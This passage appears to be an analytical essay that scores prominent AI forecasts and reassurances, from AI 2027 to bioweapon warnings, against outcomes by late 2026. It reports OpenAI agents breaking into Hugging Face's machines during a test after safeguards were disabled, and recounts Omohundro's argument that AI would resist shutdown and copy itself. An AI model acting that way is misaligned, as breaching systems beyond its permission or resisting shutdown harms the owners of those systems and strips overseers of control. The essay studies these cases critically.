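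In November 2026, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecasting model had given such rapid acceleration less than a 4% chance.

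METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index behind the estimate covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this made the work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help other developers speed up.

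Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the AI 2027 scenario is far off. Using internal data from two companies, he estimates that AI completes real research tasks with 80% reliability only if they take a person no more than about nine minutes at Google or 16 at OpenAI. By his calculation, AI 2027 overestimated the length of tasks AI can handle more than a hundredfold. His estimates count against the scenario's depiction of AI working for months without help. They don't contradict METR, because an assistant that handles thousands of short tasks can speed up research without being able to work alone for a week.

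AI 2027 has mostly predicted faster progress than has occurred, though it has probably been less wrong than people who dismissed it as fiction would have expected. Its main prediction can't be graded until 2027 is over, and none of the predictions graded so far concern the ending that made it famous.

### Help with biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI could already help with some steps in making a biological weapon. He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years it would "fill in all the missing pieces", enabling many more people to carry out large attacks. This was a forecast about what AI could do by mid-2026, so the lack of a known large attack doesn't refute it.

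The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in summer 2025 and published in 2026. In the trial, 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

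Only about nine people succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The result is good evidence that those models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

Developers' assessments are more worrying. OpenAI raised its rating for biological and chemical risk to "High" during 2025, and Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against the same danger. According to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research institute Epoch AI, a "High" rating can mean that a model meaningfully helps anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a biological or chemical threat. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met this standard at the end of 2025.

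However, a company can assign a high rating as a precaution before it has proof, and much of the evidence comes from written questions. A model may answer an expert's questions correctly and still be unable to help a beginner fix a failed experiment. Amodei's warning therefore remains unresolved, and repeating the trial with 2026 models would do more to settle it than more ratings would.

### Agents that exceed their limits

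The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. Without special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being turned off and "try to break into other machines and make copies of itself". He reasoned that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruptions. The paper had few readers outside the field, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought similar arguments to a mass audience in his 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*.

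In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's machines while trying to do well on a test. This closely matches part of Omohundro's warning. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet. She adds that its staff could have shut the agents down at any time if they had been paying attention.

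Mitchell's objection is a good reason to blame OpenAI and to doubt that the agents were beyond human control. It is a weak objection to Omohundro's warning, which was about systems without special precautions. But that warning gave no date, so it deserves less credit than a dated forecast that came true.

### Reassurances

A forecast of slow AI progress gives people a reason to put off worrying, even if the forecaster doesn't mean to reassure them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political and economic events, were among the most mistaken, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

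The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians have not finished checking the proof, but if it holds, the estimate was about 28 years too late. In 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

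Todd's evidence comes mainly from test scores and revenue, which grew unusually fast. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on total economic output and employment by now, and they were right. Some people who warned about AI also underestimated how fast it would progress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 15–30% in 2026.

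AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent predictions about AI. Five had been graded by August 2026, and only one of those had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code also counts as a failure for the industry as a whole, but it was nearly right about his own company. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that an Anthropic manager said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Todd advises assuming that whatever company leaders promise in six months will take six to 18 months. Such a forecast is false if judged only by its deadline, but it may still be the best available when compared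 with others.

Companies also give reassurances about their own systems. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that automated AI research with its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reassurance about catastrophic risk held up, but the public may have had less warning than Anthropic intended.

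| Claim | Why it got attention | What people could check | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could be misused (2019) | A company withheld its own model | Misuse of GPT-2 | Little found, though newer models brought the feared misuse |
| A simulated drone killed its operator (2023) | A colonel's account sounded like a film | Whether the test took place | False |
| Deepfakes would decide elections (2023–24) | A record year for elections | Effects on results | No convincing case |
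| AI would help with large biological attacks (2023) | An AI executive told the Senate | Help to beginners by mid-2026 | Unresolved |
| AI 2027 (2025) | A detailed story of human extinction | Dated figures | Mostly too fast; main prediction still open |
| AI would break into other machines (2008) | A bestseller repeated the argument | Behaviour of AI agents | Happened with safeguards switched off |
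| Reassurance: no famous maths problem solved until about 2054 | A large survey of researchers | Published proofs | Wrong if OpenAI's proof holds |
| Reassurance: little economic change by 2026 | A common view among forecasters | Output and employment | Right |
| Reassurance: Anthropic's July models posed low risk | The company's own risk report | METR's review | METR agreed, with a reservation |

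### Why extinction estimates remain unscored

These outcomes don't settle whether AI will kill everyone. Ball writes that Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance within a decade seems "plucked out of thin air", but humanity surviving the decade would be only weak evidence against it. The available tests measure whether people who give high estimates are good at predicting other things.

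In Epoch AI's survey at the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how AI would develop that year. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts were close to the actual results on most measures of AI ability.

| What they predicted for 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
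| Score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These worried forecasters did not generally exaggerate what AI would be able to do, but they overestimated how much the public would come to share their concern. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The organisers recruited most of the forecasters through a newsletter and posts on X, so the survey can't show whether less worried people would have done worse.

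The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a more direct comparison between people who are worried about AI and people who aren't. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. When the institute checked the short-term forecasts three years later, people with high and low estimates of long-term risk had been about equally accurate, which supports neither side.

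Daniel Kokotajlo's record is often cited in his favour. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes a 2021 blog post in which he forecast five years of AI development and got most of it right, though he expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not come. This praise comes from one of his co-authors, and Kokotajlo became well known partly because the forecast succeeded. Nobody has collected the failed forecasts from 2021 for comparison.

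A forecaster could predict every AI test score correctly without knowing whether very capable AI would pursue harmful goals or whether people could stop it. The main dispute, over the risk of extinction, depends on those two questions.

### Whether accuracy followed attention

The six warnings show no clear relationship between fame and accuracy. The false drone story spread worldwide within days, and the accurate warning about agents also became famous, though it took years to reach a large audience. We can count two of the six as broadly right (GPT-2 and the warning about agents) and the other four as wrong or undecided, though a stricter judge would not count GPT-2. Even if the six were a random sample, the true share of accurate warnings could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

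The cases also overlap. The GPT-2 and deepfake warnings were both about fake content, while AI 2027 and the warnings about biological weapons and agents were all based on the assumption that AI would improve quickly. A surprise in either area could change several verdicts at once. Most important, all six warnings are famous, so they can't show whether obscure warnings were more accurate.

Forecasters often underestimated what AI would soon be able to do and overestimated how quickly people would use it to cause harm. The misuses feared from GPT-2 came later than expected, deepfakes affected elections less than expected, and Kokotajlo overestimated how quickly people would use AI for propaganda. This pattern should be tested on more cases. If it holds, a warning that a dangerous ability is coming deserves more trust than a warning that disaster will follow within a year or two.

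Corrections reached some of the same readers as the original claims. After Hamilton's withdrawal, PC Gamer replaced the false headline with a true one, *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*. But Task & Purpose's headline, *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, still contains the claim that its article corrects, and so does the web address of Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*. PolitiFact was still addressing an Instagram video of the story on 5 June, three days after the withdrawal.

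By contrast, when AI 2027's authors moved their forecasts later, newspapers treated the change as a story of its own, including Croatia's tportal in *AI apokalipsa se odgađa* ("The AI apocalypse is postponed"). By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved their dates earlier again, so anyone who had seen only the January story was out of date.

Corrections seem to spread widely when they are surprising, as when someone known for predicting disaster changes his mind. The news that deepfakes had not decided an election was much less surprising. This is only a guess from a few cases, because headlines and web addresses don't show how many people read a claim or its correction. Platforms could test it by comparing the two audiences.

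A better test of the warnings themselves would begin before anyone knew the outcomes. Researchers could collect every AI warning published in a given month, including those hardly anyone read, define what would count as success, and check the outcomes five years later. September 2026 would be a good month to start with because the sample would include both Coxon's thread and hundreds of obscure warnings.
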